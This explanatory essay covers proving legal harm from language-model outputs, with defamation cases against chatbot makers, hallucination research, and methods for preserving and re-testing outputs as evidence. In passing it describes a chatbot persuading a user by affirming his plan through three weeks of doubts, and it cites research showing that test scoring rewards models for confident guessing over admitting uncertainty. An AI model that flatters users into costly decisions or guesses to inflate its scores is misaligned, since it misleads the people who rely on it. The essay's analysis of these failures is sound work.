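# Proving that a language model's output caused non-physical harm to a specific person

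## What has to be proved

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that composes a reply to whatever a user types. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's search results all run on such models. The text the user sees is the *output*. The *system* is the whole product, including the model, its instructions, any web search and any filters. Some outputs contain false accusations against real people, reveal private information or steer users towards bad decisions. Since 2023, people and firms in several countries have sued, or threatened to sue, the companies that run these systems. Whoever brings such a claim (the *claimant*) has to show that the output caused a harm such as a lost job, a damaged reputation, distress or financial loss.

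Three invented cases show what that involves.

A haulage firm offers a bookkeeper a job. The owner types her name into a chatbot, and the output includes a false claim that she was convicted of embezzlement. He withdraws the offer the next day without giving a reason.

A school caretaker spent two months in a psychiatric ward eleven years ago and has told almost nobody. A parent asks a search assistant about him, the output includes his stay there, and the other parents know within a week. He stops sleeping and resigns in the spring.

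A retired electrician asks a chatbot whether to put his pension into a friend's restaurant. Over three weeks, the chatbot gives him an optimistic forecast and replies to every doubt he raises. He invests the whole pension, and the restaurant closes within the year.

Each of them needs the same chain of facts:

1. the system produced the output;
2. someone received it;
3. that person believed it or acted on it;
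4. a loss followed;
5. the loss would not have followed without the output.

Courts look at whether anyone saw a statement, believed it and acted on it, according to *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), advice on such claims from the US law firm Benesch. The law sometimes lets a claimant succeed without proving every step. Delaware does not require proof that the reader believed a defamatory statement, as Judge Adams explained in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), which let an activist's suit over Google's chatbots go ahead. For certain kinds of accusation, Delaware does not require proof of a specific financial loss either. Tennessee never presumes damage, but its courts accept humiliation or emotional distress as the injury.

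Defamation law also requires proof of fault, which lies outside the chain. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, another law firm's survey, ranks fault as the largest obstacle in these cases. A private person generally has to show negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

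The bookkeeper's case has three parties: the system, the haulier who read the output, and the bookkeeper herself. Defamation always involves a third party, because a reputation exists in other people's minds, so the subject usually never sees the conversation that did the damage. The bookkeeper knows only that an offer was made and then withdrawn. If she suspects a chatbot and types in her own name, she may get a different answer, and an output that only she has read does not count as *publication*, which in law means that a statement reached at least one person other than its subject. Quinn Emanuel's view is that a single reader may be enough if the court treats the company as the speaker. But the bookkeeper has to find that reader, and then get either his cooperation or a court order for the records. The caretaker is in much the same position, except that gossip may lead him back to the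 parent who asked.

Persuasion involves only the system and the person it persuades. The electrician has the three-week conversation in his account, so he can show from the start what the system produced and that he received it. It is harder for him to prove that the output changed his mind, because he is the only witness to that and is trying to recover his pension. The haulier can at least testify about his own decision without having a share in the bookkeeper's damages.

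### Cause

A *but-for cause* is an event without which the harm would not have happened. To test for one, a court imagines the same situation without the output. The haulier might have dropped the bookkeeper anyway, because a cousin needed work. The parent might have found the caretaker's hospital stay in an old newspaper. The electrician's friend may have been pressing him for a year. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the output, so claimants rely on evidence of what the reader intended before seeing it, how soon the decision followed, what else the reader had read, and what reasons they gave others at the time.

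The output need not be the only cause. If the electrician would have kept his money without the chatbot's forecast, and would also have kept it without his friend's pleading, then both are but-for causes. The test gives an odd result when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Suppose the haulier had also heard a false rumour about the bookkeeper and would have withdrawn the offer because of either the output or the rumour. She would have lost the job even if one of them had been absent, so under a strict but-for test neither caused her loss. American courts have often avoided this result by asking whether each cause was a substantial factor in the harm. They also ask whether the harm was foreseeable enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible (*proximate cause*), and a company sued by the electrician will argue that he was an adult who made a free choice.

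Lawyers in suits over medicines and chemicals distinguish two questions about cause. *General causation* is whether outputs of this kind can cause harm of this kind. *Specific causation* is whether this output caused this person's harm. The bookkeeper can easily show general causation, because employers avoid hiring bookkeepers they believe are embezzlers. She mainly has to show why this employer changed his mind. For the electrician, both questions are open. He could cite experiments in which chatbots changed people's decisions, but experiments measure an average effect over many people. He would still need to estimate his *probability of causation*, the chance that someone who was exposed to the output and harmed would have avoided the harm without the output.

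Two White & Case lawyers argue in *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) that proving falsity and causation requires technical transparency into how the model generated the statement. This seems right for some questions, such as whether the system produced the text or whether the company could have prevented it. But it seems wrong for the but-for question in the bookkeeper's case, because the evidence of the haulier's reasons is in his memory and his messages, and nothing in the training data bears on them.

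### How sure a court has to be

In most civil claims in the United States and England, the claimant must show that the facts are *more likely than not*, which means a probability above one half, so a claimant whose evidence is evenly balanced loses. The bookkeeper could probably meet this standard with a log of the haulier's query at ten past four and a worried message from him to his business partner at twenty-five past, unless the firm could show that it had already chosen someone else.

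US law requires clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. Courts explain this as "highly probable" and attach no number to it, though judges answering surveys have tended to put it at around 75 per cent. In practice, a public figure needs evidence about particular people at the company, such as a warning they received and ignored, and cannot rely on an appalling output alone.

A long chain is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a claimant can put each of the five links at 80 per cent, given the links before it. The chance that all five hold is then

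0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. To bring the whole chain up to one half, each link would have to reach about 87 per cent. American courts do not do this sum. Judges generally instruct juries to decide each element separately, and legal theorists have argued for decades about whether that makes sense. But a claimant would be unwise to count on it. A saved copy of the output and a dated record of who read it can make the early links nearly certain, and that leaves room for the doubt that will almost always remain about the last one.

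These standards apply to a finished case. At the outset, a US company can ask the judge to dismiss the suit, and the judge then assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true. Delaware's courts ask only whether the claimant could possibly succeed. Federal courts require success to be plausible, which Adams places between possible and probable. The clear and convincing standard applies only after discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions. Adams could therefore accept, for the time being, a figure of 2.8 million recipients that came from Google's own chatbot, while noting that receipt might be hard to prove.

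A federal judge in Illinois took a similar course in September 2026 in the suit of James Keene, a former FBI operative. Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the judge let part of the claim proceed and treated it as a disputed fact whether a disclaimer that outputs may be wrong had appeared at all. A ruling that lets a claim proceed establishes very little about what happened. *Walters v. OpenAI* survived a motion to dismiss but failed once the court considered the evidence. The law firm Haynes Boone calls it the first known US decision on defamation by AI with thorough reasoning.

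An injunction, an order to stop doing something, concerns future conduct, so the claimant can often leave out the later links in the causal chain. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google after AI Overviews had associated German publishers with subscription scams. The court held Google directly liable, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). German courts decide such applications on a credible showing of the facts, and a sworn statement can be enough. A claimant who only wants to prevent a repetition need not prove fault or a loss. PPC Land reports that the order carries fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Under German procedure, that money would go to the state, not the publishers. American claimants can't count on getting such an order, because US courts rarely forbid speech before a trial has established that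 it is false.

To recover damages for a past loss, the claimant must prove every link in the causal chain except those a legal presumption supplies. The claimant must also prove the amount of the loss. If a court is sure that the output caused a bookkeeper to lose her job, it must still decide what the job was worth and how long she would have kept it.

### Legal routes

The law a claimant chooses determines which losses count. The table gives the usual position, and national and state laws vary a good deal.

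| Route | Harm the claimant must show | Causation the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Damage to reputation; some US states presume it for grave accusations, and some accept distress | The statement reached a third party and, for actual damages, led to the loss |
| Data protection (the EU's General Data Protection Regulation) | Financial loss or *non-material damage*, such as distress or loss of control over one's data | The damage resulted from a breach of the regulation; a breach alone is not enough |
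| Product liability and negligence | Usually bodily injury or damage to property; financial loss or distress alone often fails | A defect or a lack of care was a but-for cause, and the harm was foreseeable |
| Consumer protection | For a private claimant, usually a measurable loss; for a public authority, often none | For a private claimant, a misleading practice led to the loss; for an authority, the practice was likely to mislead |

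Only the bookkeeper has an obvious defamation claim. The statement about the caretaker was true, which defeats a defamation suit. In Europe he would turn to data protection law instead, and in the United States probably to his state's privacy law, which typically requires disclosure to the public at large. Benesch also suggests "false light", a US privacy claim over publicity that gives a misleading picture of someone.

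The electrician has the hardest choice. Nobody made a false statement about him, and product liability and negligence cover purely financial losses like his least well. Families of people who died after long chatbot conversations have brought product liability claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the claimants argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive extends product liability to software and to medically recognised psychological harm. It allows a court to presume the causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the link is likely. It does not cover purely financial loss. Consumer protection law may suit the electrician better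 if he can point to something misleading in how the company sold the chatbot. Public authorities also bring consumer-protection claims. Florida has brought them against OpenAI, and a federal judge has sent them back to state court, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

In the United States, a company may try to end a claim before any of this has to be proved by invoking Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider", so the victim of a defamatory Facebook post sues its author, not Meta. Many lawyers think it does not cover text that a model composes, because no other provider supplied that text. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section as a congressman, agrees, according to Reason,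 and so do Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring argues the opposite, drawing on a 2023 Supreme Court decision that treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as a passive channel for other people's posts. The comparison seems weak for an accusation that no other person ever posted, and stronger for an output that repeats a web page. Fortune (2025) found no ruling on the point in October 2025, and OpenAI chose not to raise Section 230 against Walters. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), judges have since become more reluctant to apply the section to generative AI at the dismissal stage. One ruling, *Bouck*, let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content, though Katten's *Kattison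 Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling does not bind other courts.

The Munich court had to decide a similar question, because German law had long protected Google from liability for ordinary search results. The court refused to extend that protection to AI Overviews. According to PPC Land's summary, it reasoned that Overviews use their own wording, that they contain claims found in no source, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy. So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google is set to appeal.

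### Damages so far

No court appears to have awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that no US court had done so, according to Techyes. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, followed five disputes in the United States and Australia up to 15 November 2026, and none had ended in an award. Walters lost to OpenAI, partly because he could not show any recoverable damages (Tedone, 2026). Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck for an undisclosed sum, and he is now suing Google. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is also suing Google, and its case is back in state court after a procedural dispute. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 but never did. Only Walters's claim reached a ruling on the evidence, so the lack of awards is weaker evidence about the merits of the other claims than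 it might seem.

Outside defamation, at least one tribunal has made a company pay for its chatbot's wrong answer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts and regulators holding businesses to answers that their chatbots invented. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The passenger had bought full-price tickets after the chatbot on the airline's website wrongly indicated that a bereavement discount would be available afterwards. The passenger had personally read the answer, had a screenshot of it, and could measure the loss as the difference between two fares. The chatbot was probably not a large language model, because the conversation took place in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release.

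## How models come to make false statements about real people

The false claim that the bookkeeper embezzled could have arisen in several ways. The model may have confused her with another woman of the same name who did embezzle, or with the defendant in a trial where she gave evidence. The system may have searched the web, found a page about fraud at her old firm and misread it. Or the claim may have no basis in any source. The origin affects where her lawyer has to look for proof and how likely the claim is to come up again when the next employer types her name.

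The lawyer should first check whether the system repeated an accusation from a web page, since models do reproduce errors from their training text. The company has a better argument under Section 230 if the system repeated an accusation than if it produced a *fabricated statement*, meaning a false claim without support in any source.

### Invention

Companies train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate the statistics of a huge body of text. In post-training, the company adjusts the model, partly to make its answers more accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces invented facts even when every sentence in the training text is true, and that these inventions persist because of the usual way of scoring models.

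Their proof starts from an easier task than writing, which is sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible but false. Any language model can serve as a sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration.

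The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Miscalibration is the gap between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies in the text at that threshold, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. When both are small, a model that is bad at telling true statements from false ones will also write false ones.

Models can easily tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday. If the birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no basis for preferring one date to another, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

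Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many people's birthdays are missing from the training text. Suppose that 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the text concern people whose birthday appears exactly once. Turing's estimate is that about 20 per cent of further statements of the same kind would concern people whose birthday had not appeared at all. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but their number indicates how many others are missing. The resulting bound is that a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

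The full theorem subtracts correction terms that depend on the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model and a 20 per cent share of one-off birthdays, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 per cent with a million examples and about 19 per cent with a billion. The bound is therefore useful only for very large bodies of text, which is what companies use.

The theory also applies only to pretrained models. A system that replied "I don't know" to everything would never invent a birthday, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable. The bound that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024 has an error term that grows with the size of the training text. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on that result, points out that the bound guarantees nothing once the text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probability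 is spread over unseen statements.

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests don't reward that answer. If a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", guessing a person's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose announcing a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

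OpenAI's article on the same research, *Why language models hallucinate*, shows how much guessing can matter. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions and got 75 per cent wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong. They got nearly the same share right, 24 and 22 per cent respectively.

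Everybody has a birthday, but most people have no criminal conviction, so the theory does not directly explain why a model would attribute one to the bookkeeper. In the known cases, the request often steered the model toward an accusation. *Libel by Chatbot* (Browning, 2026), a survey of such disputes by a retired Texas appeals judge, describes how a law professor researching sexual harassment cases received an output that accused a colleague, Jonathan Turley, of misconduct on a trip to Alaska. The trip never happened, and the *Washington Post* article cited in the output does not exist. In the Walters case, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit by a gun rights group. The output described Walters as the group's treasurer and accused him of embezzlement, though the real suit never mentions him. When the journalist asked for the full text of the complaint, ChatGPT invented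 one with a wrong case number.

A lawyer should want the whole conversation, including the question, because "What was she convicted of?" presumes a conviction and is more likely than "Who is she?" to lead the model to invent one.

Invented details also tend to change from one attempt to the next. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in the autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama also each gave a different, incorrect title for his doctoral thesis.

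### Two people merged into one

Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran who teaches aviation and calls himself the Aerospace Professor. A different man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, went to prison after trying to join the Taliban. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing search engine, which had an AI chatbot built in, produced a short biography that began with the veteran's business, degrees and military service. It continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison", and linked to the other man's Wikipedia page.

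Almost every clause in that paragraph was true of one of two men. Browning calls this "libel by juxtaposition" because the defamation comes from joining two sets of facts. Much of the harm came from the word "However", which implied that both halves were about the same man. Ordinary search results might have listed the two men separately, and a reader could have noticed the different spelling and the middle name.

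The error probably arises when a system retrieves pages that match a name and combines them into one summary without checking that they are about the same person. It can also happen without a web search, if a model has learned facts about two people who share a name. Either way, evidence of the error is unusually easy to find. The professor could point to the other Battle's conviction, the matching details in the output and the link.

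Battle complained to Microsoft repeatedly. According to his complaint, the false results disappeared at times and then came back under different web addresses. In July 2023 he sued for $25 million, without a lawyer. He had opened a Microsoft account in 2003, and its terms now required arbitration. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), a federal court in Maryland held that those terms covered his claims, sent him to arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold. *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) reports that a year later the court's docket still did not show whether the arbitration had finished. The clearest known example of a merged identity has therefore produced no public ruling on whether Microsoft defamed anyone. Other claimants who have accounts with the company they want to sue may also be sent to arbitration.

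The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert after what seems to have been the same kind of error.

### The right events, the wrong role

Brian Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered in 2005 that the company was bribing foreign officials and reported it. Years later, when he was mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, ChatGPT's output falsely described him as guilty of the bribery and jailed for 30 months. "It was this weird cocktail of fact in fiction," he told his local paper (The Courier, *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*). Some paragraphs had all the names, dates and places right before the false jail term appeared.

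Martin Bernklau had reported on trials around the German city of Tübingen for decades. In 2024 he typed his name into Microsoft's Copilot, and the output described him as a child abuser, an escaped psychiatric patient and a swindler of widows. These descriptions resembled those of defendants whose trials he had covered.

Both men's names appear in many texts about crimes they did not commit. Accounts of the bribery case mention the whistleblower near words like "bribery" and "guilty", and the court reporter's byline appears on hundreds of stories about offenders. A model can learn to associate a name with a crime and still get wrong who did what. This explanation fits both cases well, although neither company has published an analysis of its model's error.

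Browning classes Hood's case, like Starbuck's, as plain hallucination. That category seems too broad for anyone gathering evidence. ChatGPT invented the jail term, but the scandal was real, so a lawyer could compare the chatbot's account with the court judgment and show exactly where they differed. Hood's lawyers could also have asked ChatGPT about other whistleblowers. If it had described several of them as culprits, that would have been evidence of a general weakness rather than an isolated error about one mayor.

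OpenAI ignored the first letter from Hood's lawyers, then replied by pointing to its disclaimer. Meanwhile, he took the story to the press. OpenAI's newer model began to describe him correctly as a whistleblower, and the company made the older one return an error message when anyone asked about his past. These changes limited the damage to his reputation and therefore the sum he could hope to recover. A trial would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars, and Browning adds that Hood would have had to show how far the false claim had spread. He dropped the matter in early 2024.

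Prosecutors declined to act on Bernklau's criminal complaint because no human being had written the statements. After Bavaria's data protection authority took up the case, Microsoft removed the claims, but they returned within days. Copilot later seems to have stopped answering questions about him. No court judgment appears to have followed.

### Misread web pages

Many systems now search the web before they answer, and the model summarizes the text of several pages, often with links. Having source text should make invention rarer, but it also introduces new errors, because the summary can attach a fact from a page to the wrong party or draw a conclusion that the page does not support. Google's AI Overview named the solar company Wolf River Electric as a defendant in a real lawsuit that Minnesota's attorney general had brought against other solar companies. The Munich court found the same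 kind of discrepancy between Google's summaries and their sources.

A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. Browning gives the example of an article that recounts the manslaughter charge against the actor Alec Baldwin but omits that a judge dismissed it. Each sentence would match the source pages, but a reader would still believe something false. A claimant in such a case has to prove what the missing fact would have changed.

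The best evidence for all these errors is the set of pages the system used, as they read when it produced the output. If the output shows links, the claimant can save the linked pages and compare them with the summary line by line. But a system may also retrieve pages it does not cite, and only the company's records would show those.

### How often it happens

OpenAI tests its models with PersonQA, a set of questions and publicly available facts about people. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports hallucination rates on this test of 16 per cent for o1, 33 per cent for its successor o3 and 48 per cent for the smaller o4-mini. Techzine reports a rate of 19 per cent for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025.

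The rise in false answers from o1 to o3 surprised people because o3 was the more capable model. It also answered correctly more often, 59 per cent of the time against o1's 47. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones, but that it needed more research to understand why. OpenAI does not say whether the rates of correct and false answers are both shares of all the questions. If they are, o1 left about 37 per cent unanswered and o3 only 8 per cent, which fits the argument about guessing.

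These percentages are of little direct use to a claimant. OpenAI chose the test to draw out hallucinations, and a wrong birthplace counts as much as a false conviction. The test covers people whose lives are publicly documented, and the bookkeeper's may not be. A rate of 33 per cent on test questions also does not mean that a given sentence about her is 33 per cent likely to be false, and her clean record is much better evidence that it is false.

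OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 and o4-mini, and its newer models make fewer factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60 per cent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. The comparison used three sets of difficult prompts, including conversations that users had flagged for mistakes and hard medical, legal and financial questions. A model with web access checked the answers for errors. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a further substantial drop in errors on the flagged conversations. GPT-6 Astra was also less likely to repeat the specific error a user had reported. Neither comparison reports errors about people separately.

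Two charts that OpenAI published for its GPT-5 models include results from FActScore, a test in which a model writes biographies and a grader checks each claim separately. Without web access, between 3.7 and 37.7 per cent of claims were false, depending on which of seven models wrote them, according to *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With web access, the range for five of those models was 1.0 to 5.7 per cent, according to *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

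That is a large improvement, but it is measured per claim. A biography with 40 claims, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being false, has about a one in three chance of containing at least one error. OpenAI also produced all these figures by testing its own models.

Web search probably helps some people more than others. Famous people had little to gain, because models seldom err on facts that appear everywhere in the training text, such as Einstein's birthday, an example given by Kalai and colleagues. For a little-known person, search should help a good deal if an accurate page exists. If none does, the outcome depends on whether the model reports that it found nothing. People who share a name with a criminal may gain the least, and could even be worse off, because a search on the name brings in the criminal's pages. Battle's false biography, for example, came from a search product.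 OpenAI's figures don't separate the famous from the obscure or count people with a namesake, so these differences are inferred from how the errors arise and from a few cases.

### What each mechanism predicts

The claimant can test these explanations by putting the same question to the system several times, each time in a new conversation.

| Origin of the claim | Result of repeated questions | What a search of the record should find |
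|---|---|---|
| Invention | The details change, or the accusation disappears | Nothing that matches |
| Merged identity | The same accusation recurs with the same details | A real second person with a similar name |
| Wrong role | The same events recur, with the claimant's part in them sometimes correct | A real case that the claimant reported, exposed or gave evidence in |
| Misread web page | The claim recurs while the system retrieves the page, and stops when the page or the search results change | A page on the subject that does not support the claim |

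Agreement between separate runs can be strong evidence against pure invention. If a model picked at random among 20 equally likely crimes, three runs would all name the same one only once in 400 tries. But real models make some guesses more often than others, such as 1 January for a birthday, so agreement is weaker evidence than this figure suggests. Some products also store an answer and show it again, in which case ten identical outputs come from a single run.

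Starbuck's dispute with Meta shows how an apparent invention can persist. By his account, he was at home in Tennessee during the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. In August 2024 the output of Meta's chatbot placed him at the riot. A week later it described him filming inside the building, and by April 2025 it included a guilty plea to a misdemeanour. The accusation recurred for more than eight months, but its details kept changing. This pattern fits neither confusion with a namesake, whose criminal record would have stayed the same, nor a fresh guess each time. Perhaps the model had learned to associate activists like him with the riot. A recurring accusation is therefore not enough to prove that a model merged two people. The claimant has to find the second person and match the details, as Battle could.

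Failure to reproduce an output is weak evidence that the model never produced it. Within months, OpenAI changed what ChatGPT produced about Hood, and anyone who tested the older version after that would have seen an error message.

A more specific test for a merged identity is to add to the question a detail that applies to only one of the two people, such as a middle name, a town or an employer. If the conviction disappears from the answer when the haulier's question includes the bookkeeper's home town, and reappears when it includes the town where a namesake stood trial, other explanations are very unlikely.

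## Recording an output and tying it to the system

Repeated questions are useful as evidence only if someone other than the claimant can check the answers. Suppose the bookkeeper types in her own name and the output includes the embezzlement claim. She should take a screenshot, but anyone can alter the text of a web page in a browser within a minute before taking one, and a single picture leaves out whatever the user typed earlier. She should therefore also save the whole conversation from its first message, using the product's export function or share link, and film the screen while scrolling through it.

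At the same time, she should write down the product, the model version shown, the date and time, the account, her location and the settings, especially whether web search and memory of earlier chats were on. She should also save any pages the output links to. Her lawyer can compute a *hash* of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and email the hashes to a third party that day.

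She then repeats the request from fresh accounts, and an independent person does the same.

| What the company may argue | Step that answers it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant forged the image | An independent person gets the same output, or the company's log contains it | If nobody can repeat it, the image may still be genuine |
| The question contained the accusation | Save the whole conversation, then ask a neutral question in a new one | Real readers may have asked leading questions themselves |
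| The system drew on the claimant's earlier chats | Use a fresh account with memory and custom instructions off | Answers may still vary with location |
| A web page already made the claim | Save the cited pages and search the web for the accusation | The model may have learned it from a page that has since gone |

The person who questions the model should be independent and free to testify, which is one reason not to use the lawyer. This person needs the claimant's name and the questions but not the expected answer, and should keep every result, including those that don't repeat the harmful statement. Ideally, the testing should finish before any publicity. Once newspapers report that a bookkeeper is suing over a false embezzlement claim, her name and the word "embezzlement" appear together on the web, and later outputs may draw on those reports.

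### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the words "was convicted of" have a 0.5 per cent chance of following the bookkeeper's name, they will appear in about one answer in 200, and the model will then name a crime.

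Answers can vary even when a model always picks the most likely next piece of text. Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), used this setting on an open model and asked it 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical up to his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how many other requests a server is handling, caused the variation.

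Commercial products add further variation because companies replace models, sometimes send similar requests to different models, and run web searches that return different pages from one day to the next.

### Reporting a rate

Because of this variation, "the claim appeared in 6 of 300 new conversations on 3 and 4 March" is much better evidence than "the chatbot calls her an embezzler". Six in 300 is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent.

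Even a low rate can matter. Suppose the false claim appears in 0.5 per cent of answers to an ordinary question about the bookkeeper. If other people ask that question 200 times, the chance that at least one of them sees the claim is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63,

or 63 per cent. If they ask it 2,000 times, someone almost certainly sees it: the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000.

The company may reply that its expert asked the question 300 times and never saw the claim. If the true rate were 1 per cent, 300 answers without it would happen only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the rate is probably below 1 per cent. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean answers gives roughly this limit.) But at a rate of 0.5 per cent, 300 clean answers would happen 22 per cent of the time, so the expert's result hardly contradicts the bookkeeper's. To show with the same confidence that the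 claim probably reached none of 200 people, the expert would need about 860 clean answers.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the test matches what readers did. A rate measured in June on a new model is poor evidence of the rate in February. The number of requests is also a guess until the company discloses it. For a private person, it could be three a year.

The 63 per cent is the chance that somebody saw the claim, but the bookkeeper has to show that the haulier saw it. Suppose he remembers asking the chatbot about her but has lost the conversation, and that he would withdraw the offer 90 per cent of the time after reading the claim and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. If the claim appears in 0.5 per cent of answers, his withdrawal raises the chance that he saw it to only about 8 per cent. If it appears in 40 per cent of answers, the chance is about 92 per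 cent. Repeated testing can therefore largely replace a lost conversation when the error is frequent, as it may be when a system merges two people. When the error is rare, she needs the conversation itself or his memory of the answer.

### Did the claimant induce the output?

A company will often object that the claimant coaxed the system into producing the output. When the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, it cited ChatGPT outputs that reproduced them. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts "in order to manufacture forced regurgitation".

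The strength of the objection depends on whether the request was neutral ("Who is she?"), leading ("What was she convicted of?") or adversarial. An adversarial request is designed to elicit the accusation, for example by asking for a mock police report about her or by persisting until the system produces it.

If only the claimant made an adversarial request, the output shows little more than that the system can produce the words. A leading request is different if the haulier made it himself, because he read the answer however he worded the question, and a company can foresee that wary employers will ask leading questions. The independent tester should therefore use the haulier's wording if anyone knows it, and should report the rates for neutral and leading requests separately.

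It also helps to ask the leading question about 50 other bookkeepers with clean records. If the outputs mention a conviction for half of them, the wording of the question probably triggers the error. If only the outputs about the claimant mention one, the system has probably linked her name to the crime.

A complete log includes the user's exact words, the earlier messages, any uploaded files and any standing instructions. But one conversation can look neutral even if the claimant tried 80 others first and kept only the one that produced the output they wanted. A court should want the account's full history for the period, and a claimant who offers it unasked will be more believable.

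Other people's conversations are even better evidence, because the claimant cannot have induced the outputs in them. The judge handling evidence in the Times case considered users' logs relevant to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, which cites Reuters.

### Who holds the records

Users of the main chatbots can export their chats, so the haulier can hand over his conversation unless he has deleted it. If he won't cooperate, the bookkeeper can seek a court order against him, or sue the company and demand its logs in discovery. The EU's revised product liability directive also lets courts order disclosure.

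The company may no longer have the logs. Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that OpenAI used to keep temporary chats for only 30 days, as it did outputs sent through its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. If the haulier used a recruitment tool built on the API, the tool's maker may hold the only copy.

A claimant's lawyer should therefore send a preservation letter at once. In the United States, a company must keep relevant evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, and a letter makes it hard for the company to deny knowing that one was likely. The Times sent OpenAI a letter on 23 January 2024, four weeks after suing, asking it to keep material that included outputs containing "hallucinations or misinformation". The letter appears in a July 2026 motion for sanctions by the Times and other publishers (News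 Plaintiffs, 2026). According to the motion, OpenAI holds logs in searchable tables for 30 days before deleting or compressing them. If that is right, a letter that arrives within those 30 days and gives the exact words and time of the output is much more likely to save the conversation.

### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

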